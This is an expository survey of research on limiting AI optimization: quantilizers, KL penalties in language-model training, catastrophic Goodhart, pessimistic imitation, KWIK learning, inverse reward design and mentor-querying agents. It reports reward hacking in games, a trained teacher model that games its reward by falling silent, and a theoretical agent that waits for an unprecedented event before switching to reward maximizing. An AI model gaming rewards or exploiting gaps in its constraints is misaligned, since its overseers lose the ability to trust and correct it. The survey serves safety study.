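Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known method of this kind in 2015. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. It imitates the base distribution when $q = 1$ and gets closer to always choosing the best action in that distribution as $q$ shrinks towards zero.

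The quantilizer comes with a guarantee about costs that the utility function leaves out. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions have a total probability of $q$ under $D$. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by $q$, and it gives every other action zero. (An action on the borderline may get less than its full share.) So $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the hidden cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

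$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}$$

A quantilizer limits expected cost even if nobody knows what the cost is. Taylor introduced her paper with the danger that an AI that trades shares might crash the market. If an action drawn from the base distribution causes a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches that limit only if every action that causes a crash is in the top 1%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better. This is because a strategy that raises some action's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$ breaks the limit if all the hidden cost lies on that action.

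An agent that only aims for "good enough" has no such protection. Taylor and colleagues describe one that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the target. It could also meet the target by building a second AI that maximizes. A quantilizer seldom does either if the base distribution makes such actions very rare. Whether they are rare depends on whose behaviour the designers use, because delegation is common among people who routinely hand their work to AI systems.

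Taylor and colleagues considered the choice of base distribution the main problem. A random action from the distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to do the job. If a fraction $s$ of base actions solve the task, the quantilizer is sure to solve it only when $q$ is at most $s$, so the bound on expected cost is at best the base cost divided by $s$. Suppose people cause a disaster in one attempt out of a million. If they solve the problem in one attempt out of 1,000, the bound on the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. If they solve it in one attempt out of a billion, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that trusted people accomplish far more often than they cause disasters. A very accurate model of one person's behaviour also makes a poor base, because it may predict a single action with near certainty, and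 the top 1% is then that same action.

### Hidden benefits and three games

The derivation assumed that no cost is negative, so an action can be worse than its score but never better. Carey (2019) dropped this assumption in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Suppose the score rewards speed, and some nurses quietly check each other's doses, which prevents deaths but slows them down. The demonstrations are safe overall because the careful nurses make up for the careless ones. A quantilizer that keeps only the fastest tenth may copy the carelessness without the checks. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited and benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or ordinary maximizing.

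*When to use quantilization*, a blog post on the same mathematics, adds that many programs that combine reward with imitation do worse than one might expect. They add each action's reward to its resemblance to the demonstrations, then take the action with the highest total. This puts all the probability on one action, which could carry all the hidden harm.

Carey tested quantilizers in three games with faulty scores. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded being far to the right, and an ordinary reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner fell over. In Video Pinball, the reinforcement learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it collected points forever. The quantilizers learned from 901, 3,835 and 380 human games respectively, and did better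 than the reinforcement learner by the true measure in all three.

Imitation was a harder baseline to beat. In Hopper, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than an imitator trained on all the games, but quantilizers with larger values of $q$ did not. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee could apply only to Pinball, the one game in which hidden effects could only be harmful. Carey pointed out that the guarantee did not strictly apply to these programs, because they had only samples of human play and learned to reproduce the top ones imperfectly.

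### More than one decision

Taylor's limit applies to a single decision. Suppose an AI makes three in a row, each among 100 options that trusted people choose equally often, and only one combination is disastrous. People choosing at random would choose that combination once in a million times on average. But if the three options in it each score highest at their own step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses all of them, and disaster is certain. In general, quantilizing each of three successive steps can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to $1/q^3$. Here that factor is a million, so the limit on the probability of disaster is 1, which gives no protection.

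The AI could instead rank whole three-step plans and sample once from the top 1%. That leaves 10,000 plans, so the AI picks the disastrous one with a probability of at most one in 10,000, as with a single decision. But the selection is much weaker, because the AI samples from 10,000 plans instead of settling on one.

When each decision carries its own one-in-a-million risk, three quantilized decisions have a total risk of at most three in 10,000. After 10,000 decisions, the limit allows one expected disaster. MIRI's summary reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time. The paper generalizes a method for repeated games that assumes independent costs, an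 assumption that fails when the cost comes from the combination of steps.

### Penalties on distance from a base model

Developers of language models have used a softer limit of the same kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a base model to predict text, then learn a reward function from people's judgements of its answers, and finally train the model to earn that reward. The reward function has errors, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$:

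$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence that de Blanc used to compare world models. Here it measures how much evidence the trained model's answers $y$ give, on average, that they did not come from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that all the leading language models had such a penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) still treats it as the standard form.

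The second of these works also derives the best policy under the penalty. This policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the base model, much as a quantilizer limits the increase to a factor of $1/q$.

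The result is sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the faulty reward function scores that answer 1 and everything else 0. The trained model then gives the harmful answer about 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

A developer can also cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The cap is measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. A quantilizer has a divergence of $\ln(1/q)$ from its base, or 4.6 nats for $q = 0.01$, so one can compare the two limits directly. The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows for an action with a base probability of one in a million.

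| Divergence in nats | Equivalent $q$ | Highest probability under the quantilizer | Highest probability under a KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,026 | 2.2% | 76% |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 100% | 100% |

A KL budget allows so much more because it limits only the average divergence from the base model. The agent can behave exactly like the base model most of the time and use the whole budget on one rare action.

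KL divergence still has an advantage over some alternatives, because it becomes infinite if an action with zero probability under the base model is given any probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) compared it with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximize the faulty reward become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

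### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty makes up for errors in the reward. They wrote the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential.

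When the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that its average reward is 2. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million answers. If a new policy produces them 1% of the time, the average rises to about 22, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.08 nats. The policy can get the same rise by producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The remaining answers are the same as before, so the model has hardly improved.

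Kwa and colleagues called this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The catastrophe in their main theorem is that training fails to raise the average true value above the base model's. The average could be much lower than the base model's if the rare answers were harmful enough.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the average true value without limit. The same distinction between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors applies, under slightly stronger conditions, to a quantilizer, which picks at random among answers whose reward is above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, a stricter threshold selects mostly for error, and in the limit the answers are no better than the base model's. The quantilizer's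 limit on expected harm still holds, but the improvement that was supposed to justify the risk disappears.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (pieces of words) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point.

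These tests measured rewards, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving it. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors and true value are probably not independent in real reward models. They did not expect ordinary training with a fixed penalty to produce the bad policies their theorem describes. They were more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a set value. The model can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free some of its KL budget for them by letting its other answers get worse. A bounded reward function, such as one that cannot exceed 1, would prevent the problem because its rewards have no tail.

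### When the trusted agent is only a prediction

A bounded reward does not help if the base model is untrustworthy, and a model trained to predict people differs from those people. Training penalizes the model much more for giving a low probability to something people do than for giving a small probability to something they never do. If people never take some action and the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

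Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent can exploit this gap even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more prior weight. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ that has never happened, and then predicts that people will act to maximize the agent's reward. The second hypothesis is longer only because it must also describe the event, the reward and a search procedure. If that takes 100 extra bits, its prior weight is at least $2^{-100}$ times that of the first. Both make identical predictions before $E$, so past data can't change the ratio.

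The agent waits until $E$ happens. It can then switch to maximizing its reward, which uses about 100 bits (69 nats) of its allowance once and almost none afterwards. Even a strict-looking allowance of 0.01 nats per word adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 words, which is more than enough. The proof holds even if the trusted people are incapable of such behaviour.

More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest in your second month of life. They also mention self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

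In their experiment, the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side with a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a separate program scored the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. Fixed penalties per token had not worked well, because the agent either ignored them once it found a high-scoring strategy or never learned anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and set the budget at 10 or 20 nats.

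The teacher learned to say nothing, because each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a silent conversation had room for many replies. With 20 nats, most of the agent's divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, after which the base model itself assigned high probability to continued silence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it could not silence the conversation completely, but it used nearly all its budget moving toward silence. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

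A budget of 10 nats corresponds to something the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them. Longer conversations spread the same budget over more words, but with 10 nats silent turns were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 they were more frequent. That is a good reason to count total divergence instead of divergence per token.

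The experiment supports part of the theory by showing an agent accept a one-time penalty to enter a simple pattern that people would not follow. But that pattern was silence, which is simple anyway, so the result does not show that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple enough for a base model to give it much weight. The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues argue that trouble in this ideal case is a warning about better predictors, which will also rule things out less readily.

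### Pessimism about what has never happened

They propose changing how the imitator handles disagreement among its hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities that its hypotheses assign to an action. The pessimistic version, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns. If three such hypotheses assign an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator takes that action with probability 0%. When the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 across all actions, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human.

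As long as the true description of the human is among the plausible hypotheses, the lowest probability they assign to an action is never higher than the human's own. Limiting KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as applying the same limit to divergence from the human. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

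Cohen and Hutter had already applied pessimism to an agent's beliefs about the world. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a set of world models. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. A mentor, who may be a human, can act in its place. The agent randomly draws a model of the mentor and the world, and hands over control if the mentor would do considerably better under that model than the agent would in its own worst case. It also hands over if its worst-case expected reward is zero.

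The main theorem covers any event that has never happened, such as a disaster the designers have not thought of. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event before the mentor does. The proof uses a world model that matches the real world until the event and gives zero reward forever after. Experience cannot refute this model before the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in its set of models and avoids the event. The KL-limited agent can exploit an unrefuted hypothesis of the same form because it averages over hypotheses, whereas the pessimistic agent acts as if the worst one were true.

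The chance that the agent breaks this rule for an event $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true world model and $c_E$ is the weight of the model with the zero-reward trap relative to the true one. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and the trap version with a millionth of that. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, $\beta$ has to be above 0.99999999999. With $\beta = 0.95$ there is no guarantee at all. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action would help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

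The formula also explains why the agent can act at all, even though every moment is new in some respect. Events that take a long description have a tiny $c_E$, so the agent guards against simple novelties and ignores most complicated ones. Whether the disasters people care about are simple enough for the agent to guard against depends on the language it uses to describe the world, just as the narrowest rules for seven numbers depended on the language used to describe them.

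The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that this class of models is rich enough to detect the event, and that real rewards always stay above some fixed positive amount, so that zero can stand for ruin. The agent needs far more computing power than anyone has, except with very simple classes of models. Cohen and Hutter also show that, under these assumptions and if the true mentor is among the mentor models, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and its chance of handing over to the mentor falls towards zero. They don't give a time limit for either result. Some environments contain traps that no agent can recover from, which rules out the usual guarantees about how much a learner loses along the way.

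### Familiar steps, unfamiliar results

With enough pessimism, Cohen and Hutter's agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, but its overall behaviour can still differ from the mentor's. In their counterexample, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. Because the mentor takes both actions, the agent may choose either, and in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time however pessimistic it is. If it settled at 60% heads, an observer who began undecided between a fair coin and a 60% coin would typically be 99% sure it was the 60% coin after about 230 choices.

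The observer has never been 99% sure that the coin is biased, so by the main theorem, a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause that event. But the event is certain to happen eventually, so the flip that finally convinces the observer is probably one of the mentor's. The agent's many small departures bring the observer's confidence close to 99%, and an ordinary flip by the mentor then raises it to that threshold.

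The result here is harmless, and even welcome because heads pays more, but in other cases it could be harmful. An AI stocking a chain of burrito shops might buy flour one sack at a time, as every cook does, until a city has none left. Each purchase would pass a test of individual steps. The three-step quantilizer has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to judge the plan as a whole.

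Whole plans are harder to compare with experience. People have bought flour billions of times, but few have supplied a city, and nobody has done it twice in the same circumstances. The longer the plan, the more its base distribution depends on a model's predictions of what people would do rather than on records of what they did. A learned imitator is least reliable when making such predictions. A strict test of whole plans would also reject most inventions, because inventors usually reach new results by combining known steps.

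Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows a middle course because its events can depend on the entire history, not just the latest action. One such event could be "the city runs out of flour", and the designers would not have to name it. But the protection covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor once lets the city run out during a strike, the agent has a precedent, and it will avoid a second shortage only if its models represent "a shortage without a strike" as a separate event that has not happened yet.

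## Recognising unfamiliar situations and declining to act

An agent must notice that its concepts have failed before it can respond by stopping or asking. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a rule for handing over to its mentor, but the rule is too demanding to use in practice. Ordinary neural networks attach a confidence to each answer, but Taylor and colleagues call them "notoriously overconfident", and a network can assign high confidence to its answers even when it has learned the wrong concept.

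### Tanks on a sunny day

Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network that the US Army built to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well after so little training that the researchers became suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to sort by brightness. The story is a fable with several versions, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar failure in his own laboratory. People there had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

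Inductive ambiguity occurs when the training examples fit more than one concept that the user might have meant, and those concepts differ on some new case. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk by Jessica Taylor, gives the example of a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs. Such a classifier may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, however well it classifies house cats.

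Asking questions doesn't help if the program asks about the wrong thing. Suppose it has settled on brightness and is searching for the exact boundary. It might show the user grey images of medium brightness, and the user would answer that they aren't Soviet tanks. The program would then have a more precise threshold for the wrong concept. It would ask about an American tank in sunshine only if it were also considering tank type as an explanation.

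### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

A learning method called KWIK makes this idea exact. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed it for programs whose own behaviour affects which examples they see. The designer begins with a class $H$ of hypotheses and assumes that one of them is true. The program keeps the set $V$ of hypotheses that fit every answer it has received so far. When a new input $x$ arrives, it works out what each hypothesis in $V$ predicts:

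$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } h(x) = y \text{ for every } h \in V \\ \text{don't know} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After each "don't know", the program receives the true answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Suppose the tank classifier has two hypotheses, one that the user cares about tank type and one that the user cares about brightness. Both fit all the training pictures.

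| New picture | Prediction from tank type | Prediction from brightness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | American |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | Don't know |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | American | Don't know |

If the program encounters the sunny American tank, it requests a label, and a person labels it American. That rules out the brightness hypothesis, so the program can classify a cloudy Soviet tank without requesting another label.

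In general, each "don't know" eliminates at least one false hypothesis and never the true one. A program with a finite hypothesis class $H$ therefore outputs "don't know" at most $|H| - 1$ times, or once in the tank example, even if an opponent picks the pictures. According to Taylor and colleagues, many other methods lose their guarantees if the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks, because the new pictures no longer resemble the training data. A KWIK learner keeps its guarantee as long as its class contains the true rule for disguised tanks.

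KWIK also distinguishes new situations from uncertain ones. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 regular customers, there are about a million possible groups. A program that asks about every group it hasn't seen might ask a million questions. But there are only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so a KWIK learner asks at most 379 questions and can then predict whether groups that have never met will fight.

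The limit is less useful when the class of hypotheses is large. With a million hypotheses, the program might need to ask 999,999 questions. If each question halved the remaining hypotheses, 20 would be enough, but a KWIK learner doesn't choose its inputs. An active learner can do better by producing or looking for a picture on which its hypotheses disagree, such as an American tank in sunshine.

Some simple rules also take many questions to learn without mistakes. Consider a rule that accepts a burrito only if it has certain features from a list of 40, such as "fully cooked". A learner that rejects burritos when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them rejections of good burritos. By Li and colleagues' analysis, a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million "don't knows", because it isn't allowed to reject a good burrito either. If rejecting a burrito is harmless, the conservative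 concept is far more efficient, and asking is worthwhile only where a wrong refusal also does damage.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

Suppose the user wants to identify tanks under Soviet command, and the American army has captured a Soviet tank. On a sunny day, tank type and brightness both predict "Soviet", so the program gives that wrong answer without asking the user. Agreement among hypotheses is evidence only if one of them is true. Li and colleagues' limit on the number of questions still holds when none is true, but the answers may be inaccurate.

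If the program happens to query a case whose label contradicts every remaining hypothesis, $V$ becomes empty, which shows that the hypothesis class was wrong. But it never queries the captured tank, because the remaining hypotheses all give it the same label.

In a talk, Taylor calls this assumption one of KWIK's main problems, because the universe is too large to fit inside an agent as one of its hypotheses. Researchers have tried to weaken the assumption. Taylor and colleagues describe agnostic KWIK, which tolerates some missing hypotheses, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. Efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features.

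Taylor's talk suggests a Bayesian alternative, in which the system starts with a probability distribution $Q$ over possible rules and a better distribution $P$ exists that nobody knows. She assumed that $Q$ contains a "grain of truth":

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k} P(f) \quad \text{for every rule } f$$

No set of rules is then more than $k$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. Suppose $k$ is 1,000 and the system asks whenever $Q$ gives its answer more than a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. Before any new evidence arrives, an answer it gives without asking has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being disastrous under $P$. The arithmetic is the same as for a quantilizer. Early results suggested that a system using this method could sometimes classify well and avoid catastrophes. But someone still has to justify the value of $k$, and if $Q$ gives zero probability to a rule that $P$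 considers possible, no value of $k$ is large enough.

### Watching for a change of features

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different trigger, a change in the agent's own features. He described a model as a set of features, the environments in which it applies and a rule that predicts some features from others. An agent refines its model when it adopts one that covers at least the same environments and is better in some way, such as being more accurate. As in de Blanc's method, each new environment that translates back into the old model keeps its old reward. Environments with no counterpart in the old model have no set reward, so the old reward could be extended to them in many ways. If all the natural extensions agree about these environments, the agent can carry on. If they disagree, the reward has splintered, and Armstrong would have the agent become more cautious or ask a human.

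For the diamond maximizer, two natural rules for which atoms count as carbon would be "six protons" and "six protons with six or seven neutrons". Both rules fit the diamonds that people mine, so the goal need not splinter when the agent discovers nuclei. It splinters once the agent considers making a diamond from carbon-14, which has eight neutrons and so counts as carbon only under the first rule.

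An agent that checks only the latest change to its model of the world can miss an ambiguity in its reward. Suppose it trains on red cubes and blue eggs, tracks only their colour, and gets a reward for each red object. It then moves to a world that also contains red eggs, and later starts to track shape. If it compares its new model only with the previous one, the reward still clearly counts red objects. But every red object in training was a cube, so counting cubes would have given the same reward. Armstrong therefore wanted the agent to compare each new model directly with the one it had in training.

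The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without it, the agent would also have to consider rewards such as "count every red object except this one", and any change would splinter every goal. Armstrong used simplicity to exclude such rewards and admitted that his definition was loose. The choice of simplicity measure causes the same difficulty here as it did for conservative concepts.

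Armstrong argued that an ideal Bayesian agent would notice nothing special about an unfamiliar situation. AIXI, for example, would learn quantum physics by moving probability from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics. But AIXI changes the probabilities of programs after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm marks this change as one that might affect the meaning of a goal. He made a related criticism of quantilizers and pessimistic agents, whose parameters $q$ and $\beta$ don't indicate when to be more careful.

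A commenter replied that a classifier can be out of distribution while its features stay the same, as with the muddy diamond. In their example, a program trained only on black cats and white dogs classifies by colour and mistakes a white cat for a dog. In most deep neural networks, the commenter added, the set of features formally never changes because all learning happens in the parameters, so an alarm that monitored the feature set would never go off.

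Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies worked in both cases. The commenter agreed that they might work equally well once the trouble had started, but thought preventing it required different measures. Designers can reduce unfamiliar inputs by controlling the agent's surroundings, whereas a change of features requires changes to the learning system. The white cat resembles the sunny American tank, and a KWIK learner would ask about it if both colour and species were among its hypotheses. Neither method covers the other's cases completely. The commenter also warned against expecting measures of uncertainty to detect every dangerous situation, although they prevent many kinds of failure.

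### A robot that had never seen lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built an agent that avoids things its designer never considered. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and only about the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer writes reward weights $\tilde w$, and an agent that follows them in the training world has average feature counts $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The probability that a designer with true preferences $w^*$ would have written $\tilde w$ is then

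$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. If the training world contains no lava, the lava count is zero on every path, so the true weight on lava has no effect on this probability. The designer's reward function therefore tells the agent nothing about lava, even if its formula happens to give lava a weight of zero.

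Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the agent out of the lava. Suppose it thinks a lava square is equally likely to score −5, 0 or +5, and each ordinary square scores −1. A short route crosses two ordinary squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses six ordinary squares. On average the short route scores −2 and the detour −6, so an agent that maximizes expected reward walks through the lava. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the short route could score −7.

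The experiment used a grid called Lavaland, in which a robot had to reach a target and preferably keep off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often their agent entered lava with how often an agent that took the written reward literally did. When the robot could observe the terrain type directly, their agent reliably avoided the lava. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. The literal agent could be drawn to the lava, while their agent went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

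In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain type, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious agent again avoided the lava, but it did much worse if a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier has no label for lava and may call it a target. An agent that infers the designer's wishes from these labels can't be properly uncertain about distinctions they leave out.

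*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that an agent can consider rewards its designer couldn't write, such as a penalty for lava. But the set of rewards it considers must still include a plausible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values, where a linear reward probably couldn't represent what the designer wants. This is the same problem as the missing hypothesis in KWIK.

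Their agent also avoids good things that are new. If a pot of gold had never appeared in training, its possible weights would range as widely as those of lava, and the agent would walk around it. They expected that it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how many questions an agent needs to ask a mentor to avoid irreparable errors over $T$ steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The agent's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. It never observes these chances and can learn only from the mentor.

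The main assumption, called local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. So if the mentor braked in rain, braking in slightly heavier rain is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

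This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 100 questions, with $L = 1$. The agent has to guess in nearly every section. Each wrong guess carries at most a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, and about half that on average. The agent guesses wrong about half a million times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

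The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, is enough. A finite VC dimension is also enough if new situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. The agent keeps mistakes rare by giving each candidate policy a weight, lowering the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and following one drawn according to the weights. To limit the harm from each mistake, it checks before acting whether the nearest situation in which the mentor took the proposed action is too far away.

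As the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's chance of survival approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. But that share can fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the upper bound on it shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound reaches one tenth after a million steps if $n = 1$, and after $10^{42}$ steps if $n = 10$. This bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might ask less often.

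An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve little, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, add ordinary rewards. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which without help. Some earlier theories avoided this problem by judging an agent only from the state it had ended up in. An agent in the bad state therefore counted as a success, because nothing it did there made any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare, even if it never sees the same state twice. The limit on lost reward has the same exponential dependence on the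 number of features.

These results require a measure of distance that reflects danger, but the agent doesn't have to compute probabilities over whole world models, as Cohen and Hutter's does. Such a measure may be hard to get from camera images, where a poisoned burrito may be very close to a safe one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that existing out-of-distribution detectors could provide the measure, but whether a detector can do this without information about human values is disputed. The mentor must also be safe almost all the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

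### Do language models decline when they should?

Language models face a simpler version of the problem whenever someone asks a question that has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rested on a false premise, had no known answer or depended on personal opinion. Others lacked essential information. For example, a user might ask how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by removing everything before the final question. A model could decline by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

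Models declined almost every question in one dataset of known unknowns and almost none in a medical one. Llama models declined about equally often on average whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. The models' main fault was answering too often, since they rarely declined questions they should have answered.

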